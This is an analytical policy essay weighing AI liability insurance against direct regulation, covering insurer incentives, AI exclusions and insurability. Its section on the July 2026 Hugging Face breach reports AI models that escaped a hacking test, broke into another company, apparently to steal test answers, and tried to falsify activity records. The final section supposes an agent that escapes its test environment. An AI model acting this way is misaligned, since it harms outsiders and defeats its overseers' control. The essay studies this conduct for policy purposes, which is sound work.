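An insurer can lose far more than a verifier by overlooking a common fault. In the earlier example, Bexley pays a $15 million premium and the insurer expects costs of $13.5 million, leaving a profit of $1.5 million. If the insurer ignores a fault that doubles those costs, it should expect to lose $12 million. If it insists on a repair and Bexley leaves, it gives up only the $1.5 million profit. Unlike the verifier, the insurer therefore has a good reason to be strict even if no official is watching.

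This works much less well for rare disasters, which an insurer can underprice for decades before a claim exposes the mistake. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have documented insurers underpricing risks to gain market share. Weil accepts that having money at stake isn't enough. He wants insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover, and developers to pay part of each loss themselves.

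An insurer can also save money by helping a customer avoid blame. Cyber insurers' lawyers did this when they kept the findings of breach investigations out of writing. Trout's summary of the critics' evidence also includes insurers that encouraged customers to do box-ticking exercises. Suppose Bexley could spend $2 million to make its agent safer, or $200,000 on paperwork that would make the company look careful in court. If either would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $3 million, the insurer would prefer the paperwork. A verifier paid by Bexley might also accept the paperwork, but it wouldn't save on claims by doing so.

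Insurers may lobby for safety rules and against liability, because both can reduce the claims they pay. Car insurers, for example, campaigned for airbags. But over time insurers also depend on liability, because customers who fear lawsuits less will buy less insurance. If a legislature halved what Bexley could owe for accidents, the insurer's premium would eventually fall to $7.5 million and its profit to $750,000 a year.

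But if the change also applied to accidents covered by a policy the insurer had already sold, the insurer would save half of its expected costs, or $6.75 million, which equals nine years of the profit it would give up. An insurer that had sold its policies too cheaply would have an even stronger reason to ask for such a law.

A mutual would have a more lasting reason to lobby against liability, because its owners would be the frontier developers, who would save money every year if victims could claim less. They might be strict with one another about safety while jointly opposing laws that made all of them pay more. This is a serious drawback of a mutual, the type of insurer Trout prefers, even if its inspections were excellent.

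A captive insurer, which is owned by the company it insures, has the weakest reason to be strict, since its parent can replace managers who ask for expensive safeguards. State insurance regulators would check whether the captive could pay claims, but they don't normally judge the safety of its parent's products. California's SB 813 directs officials to consider whether an independent verification organization (IVO) is free from the control of the company it assesses, and a pure captive would plainly fail that test. An insurance mandate that accepted captives would therefore hold insurers to a looser standard of independence than SB 813 applies to IVOs, even though developers don't have to hire an IVO.

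### Who would profit from each system

Several people who make these arguments work for organisations that could gain from them. Trout's employer, AIUC, certifies AI agents for insurance, and an Anthropic co-founder has invested in it. That investment would matter most if AIUC had to judge Anthropic's own models. Trout says AIUC didn't pay for the 2025 paper, which the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported.

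The paper's conclusions don't obviously suit AIUC either. Trout rejects a broad mandate that would make many developers and deployers buy insurance, even though such a mandate would probably bring AIUC a lot of business. A single mutual for a few frontier developers might bring it none. Still, an AI insurance company benefits when legislators see insurance as a serious form of regulation, whichever mandate they choose.

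Fathom sponsored the CSIS study, as CSIS discloses. The study recommends that governments license IVOs and defends them against Weil's objections. It wrongly claims that nobody supervised the rating agencies, which exaggerates how much IVOs differ from them. It also says that Illinois sets no standards for its auditors' independence, although the Illinois act forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the developer. Both errors favour Fathom's model, but that doesn't prove the sponsorship caused them. The study's evidence that insurers are withdrawing from AI doesn't depend on its case for IVOs.

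The IVO model is also connected to a developer because Jack Clark, who wrote the 2023 proposal with Hadfield, co-founded Anthropic. Under their plan, Anthropic would have to pay for oversight but could choose among the licensed regulators. Weil, a law professor, studies liability for catastrophic AI risk and advises legislators on AI policy. His essay mentions no job with an insurer or a verifier, though a mandate would put into practice the approach he has spent years defending.

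## Which AI harms would each system miss?

Even a strict insurer has no financial reason to prevent a harm it won't pay for. During 2026, many American insurers have been reducing their coverage of AI harms. Public agencies also miss some harms, because a rule covers only the companies and dangers its drafters chose to include.

### What insurers cover now

A standard clause that excludes generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code) from general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses buy these policies to cover claims such as injuries to customers. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, drafted the clause, and any American insurer that uses its forms can add it. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August.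 No admitted product (one from an insurer licensed in the customer's state) replaced the lost cover.

Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure the customer. The shop's general liability insurer would ordinarily pay. If the policy excludes injuries "arising out of" generative AI, the insurer can refuse. The phrase is vague, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. For example, if the chatbot's advice was right and an employee misread it, the shop and its insurer could disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI.

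The insurer W.R. Berkley filed broader wording, which excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the injured customer alleged that AI had written the shop's safety leaflet, the insurer could use this wording to refuse to pay, even if a person had written all of it.

State commissioners have approved most of the exclusions insurers requested, but insurers don't have to apply them. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion, according to CSIS. Other insurers still cover AI losses but pay only a small fraction of the policy limit for them.

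Many businesses may not know which of these applies to them. In a survey by the Geneva Association (2025), more than 60 per cent of medium and large businesses believed that their existing policies covered generative AI. According to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November 2026, and most brokers' clients hadn't checked theirs. John Doyle, head of the broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

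CSIS illustrates insurers' retreat with a grid of 14 AI harms and eight kinds of policy, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. This count exaggerates the gap in coverage, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given harm. An employment policy, for example, isn't meant to pay for a product recall. The grid also can't show the effect of this year's exclusions, because it adapts work that the broker Aon published in 2023.

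Businesses can buy affirmative cover instead, but only in small amounts. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and AIUC offers $50 million, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Either policy would be enough for Bexley in an ordinary year, when it expects about $10 million of claims, but neither would be enough for a leading developer. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million as of October 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic has agreed to pay to settle one copyright lawsuit.

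### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposed nine tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in October 2025:

| Test | What insurers want | The concern about generative AI | Outright failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic checks, it's hard to tell whether failures are random | No |
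| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can afford the worst loss | A failure in health care or finance could do widespread damage | Yes |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be very expensive | Yes |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to price, across many similar customers | There are few records, and customers use AI in very different ways | No |
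| Information asymmetry | The customer doesn't know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check systems and safeguards | Yes |
| Premiums | They cover the insurer's costs, and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small businesses | No |
| Policy limits | They are high enough for customers | Insurers may offer only low limits | No |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Policymakers may object to cover for harmful or biased content | No |
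| Legality | The law permits the cover | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing | No |

In one place, CSIS lists loss frequency instead of average loss among the failures. The online edition of the Geneva Association's report *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) names the three failures in the table. It also calls the ratings subjective and invites insurers to dispute them.

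An insurer can avoid two of the failures by selling policies with low limits. If Armilla's limit is $25 million, a single claim can't cost it more than that in damages, however much harm the AI system does. The customer or the victims bear the rest. Insurers will therefore often cover a risk described as "uninsurable", but only up to a modest sum.

A low limit does less to address information asymmetry. If Bexley knows that its agent has begun to make more mistakes and the insurer doesn't, Bexley has more reason to buy the policy at the old price. In the Geneva Association's survey, businesses that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance, which may be a sign of this problem.

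The average loss is hard to estimate because losses vary so much. CSIS lists losses that it attributes to AI systems generating false content, from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's error cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The settlement doesn't belong on the list because it was about pirated books. The losses still vary widely without it, since the list also includes $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to fraudsters who used a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI.

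### The case for optimism

Abraham and Sharkey think the fears about insuring AI are exaggerated. They argue that several kinds of liability insurance already cover AI losses without mentioning AI, and they expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also want courts and scholars to consider each kind of harm separately. Insurers might struggle to price copyright claims against AI developers, for example, but that doesn't mean they can't cover a delivery robot that breaks someone's leg.

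A study of 559 federal court opinions involving AI found that judges had mostly applied existing legal doctrines, according to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. Insurers can estimate their liability more easily if courts treat injuries from robots much like injuries from other machines.

Kenneally (2026), in *Artificial Insurance*, disagrees about existing policies, finding that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave businesses exposed to significant AI harms. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports that Kenneally said in a November podcast that insurers were removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it, and that standard cyber precautions hadn't helped in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Kenneally's new company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, so it would benefit if insurers accepted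 that they lacked such evidence.

To find out which AI threats insurers cover, Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats, such as invented facts and hijacked agents, with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. Insurers had taken a discernible position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Leung and colleagues classified 243 of these as affirmative cover, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded.

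These findings don't show that insurers cover most AI losses. Of the 26 items, 14 were AI products or add-ons, which helps explain why affirmative cover came out ahead. The researchers usually couldn't see the actual policies, so they counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they call their figure for affirmative cover an upper bound.

They also mention a companion study of 3,054 real AI incidents, which found little connection between the threats insurers cover and the ones that occur. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy when the world changes but the model doesn't, yet the study found no incidents of it. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent threat, and only three products covered it. (Drift may cause losses that nobody reports publicly, so the comparison is probably unfair to the insurers that cover it.)

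Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about ordinary accidents, and their advice to consider each kind of harm separately is sound. But cyber insurance, their favourite precedent, is also evidence against their view, because cyber insurers built a thriving business while excluding some of the worst attacks.

### Four groups of harm

AI harms fall roughly into four groups: those that insurers can cover, those that hit many companies at once, those too large for anyone to pay for, and those for which nobody is liable.

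The insurable group includes most everyday mistakes by chatbots and agents. Leung and colleagues found eight products that claim to cover invented facts, more than for almost any other threat. When one of Bexley's agents sends a refund to the wrong account, the loss is moderate, someone notices it, and it is usually unrelated to losses at other companies. Frontier AI laws largely do not address such mistakes.

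Harms that hit many companies at once are different because insurers rely on most customers having no claim in a given year. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance each year of a $1 million AI loss. It expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will almost never get more than 20 claims, so $20 million will almost always be enough to pay them. If every customer uses the same model and loses money only when that model fails, the insurer still expects to pay an average of $10 million a year, but it will typically pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

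European rules would require this insurer to have about $1 billion available, because insurers must be able to survive a one-in-200 event and the failure is likelier than that. If investors want 8 per cent a year for providing the part of that sum that premiums don't cover, the insurer would have to charge each customer about $83,000 a year for cover that pays out $10,000 a year on average. If losses were independent, it could charge about $11,000.

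Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers the combined losses from an AI failure that affects many insurers' customers. They consider this the only AI risk that poses a new problem for insurance, and they conclude that no customer would plausibly pay a premium high enough to cover such a failure in full. An insurer could look for customers who use different models, but most businesses get theirs from a few developers.

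A public agency could limit this kind of harm by ordering a faulty model off the market. But Leung and colleagues point out that a withdrawal can also cause losses for everyone who uses the model. After the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, customers lost access to two models for 19 days.

Some harms are too large to pay for even if only one developer causes them. Calder's $100 billion accident would use up the company's own $20 billion and the roughly $20 billion that private insurers could provide, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear the remaining $60 billion. *AI Insurance Is Expensive* (Levine, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which AI wipes out humanity and nobody pays because nobody is left to sue. An insurer therefore has no financial reason to charge more for the risk of human extinction. An agency can still forbid a developer to take that risk if it recognises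 the danger in time.

Insurers never face claims for the remaining harms because nobody can successfully sue over them. Suppose AI-written scam messages lead ten million people to spend $5 each on better filters. The total cost is $50 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $5, and the victims don't know whose model wrote the messages. The Geneva Association's report covers only harm to businesses and leaves societal risks, such as election deepfakes and declining public trust, to other research.

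The law can also block claims by people who know who harmed them. American courts used to dismiss most lawsuits over harmful algorithms early, citing free speech and Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Henson finds in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* that courts are beginning to let some of these cases proceed.

If such a claim succeeds, the company's insurer may still refuse to pay it. In a case against Character Technologies, the plaintiffs alleged that a chatbot had caused psychological and emotional harm. General liability policies cover "bodily injury", and PropertyCasualty360 (2026) notes that it's unclear whether this kind of harm counts as one. A company could become liable for a new kind of injury before its insurer had a reason to help prevent it.

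### The Hugging Face breach as an insurance claim

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it usually puts on public products, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, according to Garlick's *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*.

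Nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, which believes they were trying to steal the answers to a test. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (Rosanes) examines whose insurance policy might pay. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had announced a claim at the time.

Hugging Face could first claim on its own cyber policy for the cost of investigating the breach and repairing its systems. Rosanes thinks most such policies cover a breach only if it involves an unauthorised person or malicious code that a person has sent, and an AI model acting by itself is neither. But Leung and colleagues observe that stolen passwords and stolen data fit ordinary cyber wording well even when an AI model is involved in the attack. If Hugging Face's policy covers "unauthorised access" without limiting who or what gains it, the company seems to have a good claim. Most cyber policies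 also had no express AI exclusion as of May, according to Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026).

Hugging Face could also sue OpenAI. If Hugging Face's insurer had already paid, it could normally sue OpenAI itself to get the money back. OpenAI would then look for a policy of its own that covered the claim. Both companies' policies are private, but the usual wording of each type suggests where the arguments would arise:

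| Policy | Why it might pay | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's cyber policy | An intruder got into its systems without permission | The wording may require a human attacker |
| OpenAI's general liability policy | OpenAI's activities harmed an outsider | These policies usually cover injuries and physical damage, not damage to data, and may exclude AI |
| OpenAI's technology liability policy | OpenAI's technology went wrong | These policies usually cover mistakes in work for customers, and this was an internal test |
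| OpenAI's cyber policy | OpenAI failed to secure its own test environment | These policies mainly cover attacks on the policyholder |
| Any affirmative AI policy OpenAI has | It expressly covers some AI losses | Most such policies cover poor performance and false outputs, not escapes from tests |

OpenAI would probably find it harder to claim, because its loss falls in a gap between policies that insurers wrote for other purposes. Fenwick warned of this outcome in its advice on 2026 renewals. An insurer might also be able to cancel the policy if OpenAI had concealed that it ran tests without the usual safeguards.

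OpenAI can probably afford to compensate Hugging Face without insurance. The gap in cover matters more for safety, because an insurer that doesn't cover escapes from tests has no reason to inspect a developer's test environment. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* (2026) warns that some companies may now face restricted cover, new exclusions or much higher premiums. A higher premium could encourage a developer to contain its models better, but an exclusion would leave the insurer with no financial stake in whether it does.

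The case would be more complicated if a customer had been running the models. Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* explains that a victim might sue the developer, the platform, the deployer and the user, each with its own insurers, who could then argue over which should pay first.

The developer may also have limited what it owes the deployer. OpenAI's standard business terms generally cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a bank pays Bexley $60,000 a year on similar terms, and the bank's AI agent breaks into a supplier's computers and does $2 million of damage. If a court makes the bank pay the full amount, the bank can recover at most $60,000 from Bexley. If the bank's insurance excludes harm caused by AI, the bank bears the other $1.94 million. The cap doesn't bind the supplier, which never agreed to it and could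 sue Bexley directly.

AI safety laws would also have missed much of the July breach. California's duty to report a loss of control applies only if someone is hurt. According to Rosanes, the models worked on ways to falsify records of their activity, but California's rule on reporting deception is narrow too. The New York and Illinois laws and the EU's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. A fine under any of these laws would not have repaired Hugging Face's systems.

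### Where direct regulation falls short

Laws with revenue thresholds leave out smaller developers, even if their models are as dangerous as those of larger rivals. An insurer can cover a company of any size, but small companies are less likely to buy cover. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 70 per cent of medium and large businesses said they would pay at least 10 per cent more to insure generative AI risks, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the smallest businesses. Without a mandate, insurance could miss many of the same companies.

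It is hard for any one government to hold foreign developers accountable. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the country where it operates can pursue the local company, but it's unclear whether the American developer owes anything. The same problem arises when an American hospital uses a foreign model. The EU can threaten to keep a foreign developer out of its market, but that does little against a developer that gives its model away and has no European customers.

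No agency can recall every copy of an open-weight model. A user can remove its safeguards and keep running it after the developer has withdrawn it. A hospital's insurer has some influence over the hospital's use of such a model, because it can charge more if the safeguards are weak or refuse coverage. But the Geneva Association warns that insurers struggle to verify safety measures in models that other people can modify. Insurers also can't influence criminals who download a model to write malware, because those criminals won't apply for insurance.

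Legislators also can't list every danger in advance. A new kind of disaster might not fit any of the categories in California's definition of a catastrophe. Tran argues that even detailed lists of risks can't reliably predict harms that appear only once people use a system.

When a policy doesn't mention AI, its "silent cover" can pay for AI accidents that neither the insurer nor the customer foresaw. For example, a shop's policy that covers injuries to customers may pay if an AI system injures one in an unforeseen way. The insurer won't have done anything to prevent the accident, but the victim has a better chance of compensation. A broad AI exclusion removes this cover.

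Small penalties weaken the rules that do apply. A $1 million fine, for example, wouldn't persuade Calder to take its precaution. A larger fine could, but the money would normally go to the state, so victims would still need a lawsuit or a special fund to be compensated.

Tran thinks AI policy has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected what happens to victims afterwards. The EU has revised its law on defective products to account for how hard it is for victims to prove what an AI system did wrong. But it never adopted a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased victims' burden of proof in other cases. Governments could compensate victims directly, as some do for people injured by vaccines. Tran questions whether taxpayers should pay for harm caused by AI companies' products, since vaccination benefits the public more clearly than many of those products do.

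Neither system does much about deepfake fraud against individuals, even though it is the most common threat in Leung and colleagues' companion study. Suppose a criminal uses a modified open-weight model to imitate a grandson's voice and persuades a pensioner to send $5,000. The criminal has no liability insurer, the model's developer may be abroad or below every threshold, and $5,000 is far too little to count as a catastrophe. The police can try to find the criminal under ordinary fraud law. The new deepfake policies mostly help businesses, and even these may cover experts to respond to the fraud but not the stolen money.

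## By what right would insurers set safety rules for the public?

An insurer that covered a hospital's use of Bexley's agent could require a nurse to approve every prescription, or let the agent prescribe alone for a higher premium. Patients would be affected by this choice but have no say in it. CSIS is uneasy about this because insurers aren't "democratically accountable" and don't have to weigh any public interest beyond their own losses.

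The policy is a private contract, so patients can't vote on its terms and will probably never read them. A company that an insurer refuses to cover has a grievance too, because an insurer can usually turn away a new business customer without explaining why. By contrast, an American agency that denies a licence must normally give reasons and defend them in court if the applicant sues.

An insurer's losses are also a poor guide to what the public wants. Suppose a rural clinic uses the agent to advise 10,000 people who would otherwise get no medical advice. Two of them get bad advice, sue, and win $1 million each. The insurer pays the $2 million but gains nothing from the help the other 9,998 received, because they couldn't have sued over advice they never got. Unless the clinic can afford a much higher premium, the insurer may demand limits on the agent that an official who counted the benefits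 would reject.

Insurers can be too permissive as well. At the top of Trout's estimated price range, a $2 billion catastrophe policy would cost $200 million a year. An insurer with no other costs would break even at that price if the developer had a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that used up the whole policy. A rich developer could pay the premium, but voters might not accept that level of risk however much the developer paid.

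Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, use the term "democratic deficit" for this kind of problem, in which private bodies make choices about values that publicly accountable bodies should make. Their plan leaves those choices to governments, whereas under Trout's mandate the insurer would decide how likely a catastrophe could be before it refused to sell coverage.

### What state officials supervise

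Trout prefers insurance to other market-based schemes partly because he considers its regulation "more or less a solved problem." But American states have succeeded mainly at making sure insurers can pay claims. According to CSIS, state commissioners oversee insurers' solvency and protect consumers, but generally don't tell insurers which risks to accept. The commissioners' national association adopted a bulletin on AI in 2023, but it covers insurers' own use of AI, not their customers'.

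Voters have some control over state insurance commissioners. Eleven states elect theirs, and in most of the others the governor appoints one, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *States maintain iron grip on insurance regulation*. A few commissioners also have safety duties. Alabama's commissioner manages the state fire marshal's office, according to NAIC's *Organization of State Insurance Departments* (2025). New York's new AI office likewise shares a department with the state's insurance supervisors.

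Commissioners review the wording of many ordinary policies, but much less of what "surplus lines" insurers sell. These insurers take on risks that ordinary licensed insurers don't want, and states generally don't approve their prices or policy forms. In *What is Surplus Lines*, their trade association, WSIA, describes them as "uniquely qualified" to cover new risks with no record of losses. Trout expects several of them to compete for AI business if a broad mandate creates the demand. A commissioner may therefore never review the specialist policy that sets rules for a shop's chatbot, even after examining the standard clause that excludes AI from the shop's ordinary policy.

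Captives may get even lighter treatment. Birny Birnbaum, a consumer advocate, told InsuranceNewsNet that states compete to attract them, sometimes by loosening their rules.

### Is approving an AI exclusion a safety decision?

Florida, Connecticut and Maryland have approved the most insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Florida's insurance code gives officials little room to consider safety. Under the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023), they must reject a policy form that breaks the code, misleads customers or is too badly printed to read, among other listed faults, but they may not reject one for any other reason. Danger to the public isn't listed, so officials would have to accept a clear and honest exclusion even if they expected it to end insurers' inspections of hospital AI.

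The same list bars insurers from excluding HIV and AIDS. Florida's legislators evidently thought that decision too important to leave to insurers, and they could forbid some AI exclusions in the same way.

In practice, regulators rarely reject generative AI exclusions outright. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, reports figures from Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings. In the first months of 2026, regulators approved just over 41 per cent of these exclusions and rejected fewer than 1 per cent outright. The approval rate is far below the 80 per cent that The Information reported, perhaps because many filings were still pending or because the two counts covered different insurers. Regulators objected to vague definitions, excessive breadth, conflicts with state AI laws, and wording that freed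 the insurer from defending its customer in court. Apart from those about conflicts with AI laws, these objections mostly protect the policyholder.

In states with "file-and-use" laws, officials don't have to decide whether to approve a policy form. An insurer can treat it as approved if they don't reject it by a deadline.

The main participants are Verisk's drafters, the insurer and the state's reviewers. A business may learn of the exclusion only when it renews its policy, and its customers may never learn of it. Insuraviews collects the filings from all 50 states and sells searches of them, so they are easier to study than the federal government's unpublished framework for testing AI models. But each commissioner sees only one state's filings, and CSIS says no institution, including the US Treasury's insurance office, has a national picture of which AI risks businesses can't insure.

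Officials would also take a risk by rejecting every AI exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's clauses, told Insurance Journal (2026) that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". A shop could then lose its cover for customers who slip on wet floors because its insurer did not want to cover its chatbot.

An exclusion mainly determines who pays for an accident, but that also affects how careful people are. A hospital that loses its AI cover might supervise the agent more closely, stop using it, or carry on as before with no insurer checking. To judge which is most likely, a commissioner would need evidence about hospitals and AI that the approval process doesn't collect.

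### Consent when there is only one insurer

Defenders of insurance can reply that a company agrees to its insurer's terms, can look for a better offer, and doesn't face prosecution for refusing. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that policyholders may have the most influence over how far AI exclusions spread, because they can bargain at renewal. She also expects some insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

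This is a good reply for a large company with several offers. It's weaker for a small one if most insurers use the same wording. Insuraviews found that seven insurers made more than 60 per cent of the generative AI exclusion filings, which relied heavily on Verisk's language. The company's consent also doesn't amount to consent from the patient, who never saw the policy.

Another reply is that the public still controls the framework. Courts and legislatures decide what a company owes its victims. Legislatures can also decide who must carry insurance, how much they must carry, and what insurers must disclose, and they can vote on the safety rules themselves. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, but its model codes bind builders only after a state or local government adopts them. An insurer's conditions for Bexley would take effect without such a vote.

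CSIS adds that detailed federal rules have often been politically impossible or out of date by the time they passed, so if insurers don't set safety rules, nobody may. That is a practical reason to let insurers act, but it doesn't give patients any say in what insurers do.

The argument from consent fails almost completely under Trout's narrow mandate, because it would probably leave frontier developers with only one insurer. The United States and its European allies used insurance in a similar way in 2012, when they cut off liability coverage for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require this coverage, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply.

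In that case, governments made the decision. Under Trout's mandate, the underwriters of a mutual owned by Bexley's competitors could stop Bexley from developing frontier models by refusing to cover it. Bexley couldn't get cover elsewhere, and continuing without it would be illegal. The refusal would work like a denied licence, except that Bexley would have no right to reasons or an appeal unless the legislature had provided one.

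American courts have been wary of private bodies with this much power. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. More recently, FINRA, a private body that nearly every American securities firm must join, tried to expel a firm called Alpine. The expulsion would have taken effect before a federal agency could review it. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that a federal appeals court thought Alpine would probably win its constitutional challenge. Under the doctrine the court applied, a private body may use government power only if an accountable agency can approve, reject or change what it does. The court reasoned that expelling a firm from FINRA in effect expelled it from the industry.

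The ruling wouldn't necessarily rule out an AI insurance mandate. FINRA enforces federal securities rules, while an insurer would be deciding what to do with its own money, as car insurers do. But drivers can choose among many insurers, and a single AI insurer owned by its customers would be much more like FINRA.

A legislature could require the mutual to give reasons for refusing coverage and let a public agency overrule the mutual. The agency would then have to judge whether Bexley's model was too dangerous to insure, so it would need much of the expertise the mandate was supposed to make unnecessary. The law could instead require the mutual to cover every developer, much as states ensure bad drivers can get car insurance. That would prevent unfair refusals, but the mutual could no longer stop a reckless developer and could only charge it more.

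Weil's plan fits the argument from consent better because its insurers compete. But it depends on several insurers wanting to sell the coverage, and Trout expects almost none to offer more than about $500 million of AI catastrophe cover.

### Would the state lose its own expertise?

An agency that could overrule the mutual would need staff who understood frontier AI, and relying on private enforcers might make such staff harder to keep. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, made this argument in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (The Dispatch, July 2025). He wrote that if private bodies do the technical work, officials have less reason to stay close to experts and the industry, and legislators can grow complacent. Only the government has the power to act on the gravest dangers in an emergency, but by then it may not understand them.

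Leicht was attacking the early version of California's SB 813, which offered certified developers immunity. Some of his objections don't apply to insurers. For example, he warned that the bill would discourage reform of liability law, because developers would pay for protection only if they feared unpredictable courts. Insurers prefer predictable courts, which make claims easier to price. He also objected that private regulators couldn't stop a reckless release. That's true of voluntary insurance, but if insurance were mandatory, an insurer could stop a release by refusing to cover the developer.

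He also doubted that the threat of lawsuits would deter people who think their next model will transform the world. A premium they could afford might not deter them either.

His worry about lost expertise applies to insurers as much as to verifiers. Fathom campaigns for private verifiers, but its *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* concedes a related point, that self-regulation by an industry can weaken political support for binding rules.

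Leicht's main evidence is the failure of the credit-rating agencies before 2008. That failure shows that officials examined the agencies too late, but not that they had understood mortgage securities and then forgotten. Cyber insurance is better evidence for his view, if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that officials neglected reporting rules because they were counting on insurers. But CSIS's account suggests that Congress was slow anyway, and nobody can know whether it would have acted sooner if cyber insurance hadn't existed.

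Trout calls the concern "very warranted" but replies that private and public enforcement can strengthen each other. He notes that private regulators may work harder when they fear the government will step in. Companies and agencies can also pool data, as they do on cyberattacks against American banks. Insurers sometimes try a safety measure and then lobby the government to require it, as they did with airbags. Trout says a complete analysis would need its own paper.

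When car insurers campaigned for airbags, a federal agency already had the engineers and the legal power to require them. The nuclear industry's private inspectors could likewise call on the NRC. These cases show that private enforcement can work well beside a capable agency. They don't show that an agency with little expertise will gain more of it while insurers do the work, as his argument requires. The threat of government action is also less effective if everyone knows the government lacks the staff to carry it out.

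Events in 2026 don't yet support Leicht's prediction. AI insurance and private testing grew, while the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine developers and New York created its own office. But insurers still do very little to police frontier developers, so legislators have had no reason to think insurers were already policing them adequately. Leicht would accept private governance if governments built up their own expertise at the same time.

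### Who pays when small firms can't get cover

Insurance terms that a large company can easily meet may ruin a small one. At Trout's estimated rates, $2 billion of catastrophe cover would cost Bexley 12 to 20 per cent of its revenue each year, but would cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue less than half a per cent.

Trout suggests that the required cover could depend on how much business a developer does. If Bexley needed a fiftieth of the cover, $40 million, it would pay $2.4 million to $4 million at the same rates. Bexley could afford that, but a little-used model can still help someone make a pathogen, and $40 million wouldn't compensate many victims. Trout also wants to bar pure captives, partly for the sake of smaller developers. If the largest developers insured themselves, he thinks, the rest of the industry would be left "out in the cold".

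AI developers' contracts push most losses onto their customers. CSIS points out that large customers can absorb these losses or pass them on, but small ones often can't. Small businesses that only use AI may not find suitable insurance either. In 2024 the insurer AXA XL began to offer AI cover as an addition to its cyber policies, but only to companies that developed or deployed their own models, not to those that used a service such as ChatGPT. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, warned in Tech Policy Press that small European companies, which mostly use other companies' AI, could lose out if insurers took the lead on safety.

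When a small business can't get AI cover, its customers can lose too. Suppose a clinic has $300,000 in assets and no AI cover, and a patient wins a $2 million judgment over advice from the clinic's AI agent. The clinic goes bankrupt, and the patient never gets the other $1.7 million. If the clinic stops using the agent instead, its patients lose whatever good the agent did, and some may move to a hospital chain that can still get insurance.

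Public rules can shift costs onto victims too. A law that exempts small developers may leave the people they harm with less protection. But legislators have to write the exemption into a public statute, and they can change it if voters object. In July 2026, for example, the EU openly eased some of the AI Act's requirements for smaller companies.

China's government has intervened in the supply of insurance. In March 2026 four of its agencies issued guidelines that named AI as a priority for specialised insurance and called for a national system of reserves to support that insurance. CSIS thinks this will protect Chinese companies from the squeeze that small American ones face, but wouldn't want the United States to copy a system that relies on state-controlled insurers.

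## How could insurance and public regulation be combined?

Almost nobody in this debate wants insurers or public agencies to work alone. The proposals for combining them differ in what the state would have to do and in who could keep a dangerous model off the market. Suppose a company called Bexley has trained a new agent. In 3 of 100 test runs, the agent escaped from its test environment and used stolen passwords to enter other computers. The escapes have hurt nobody so far, and Bexley's managers want to release the agent next month without finding the cause, because a rival is about to launch a similar product.

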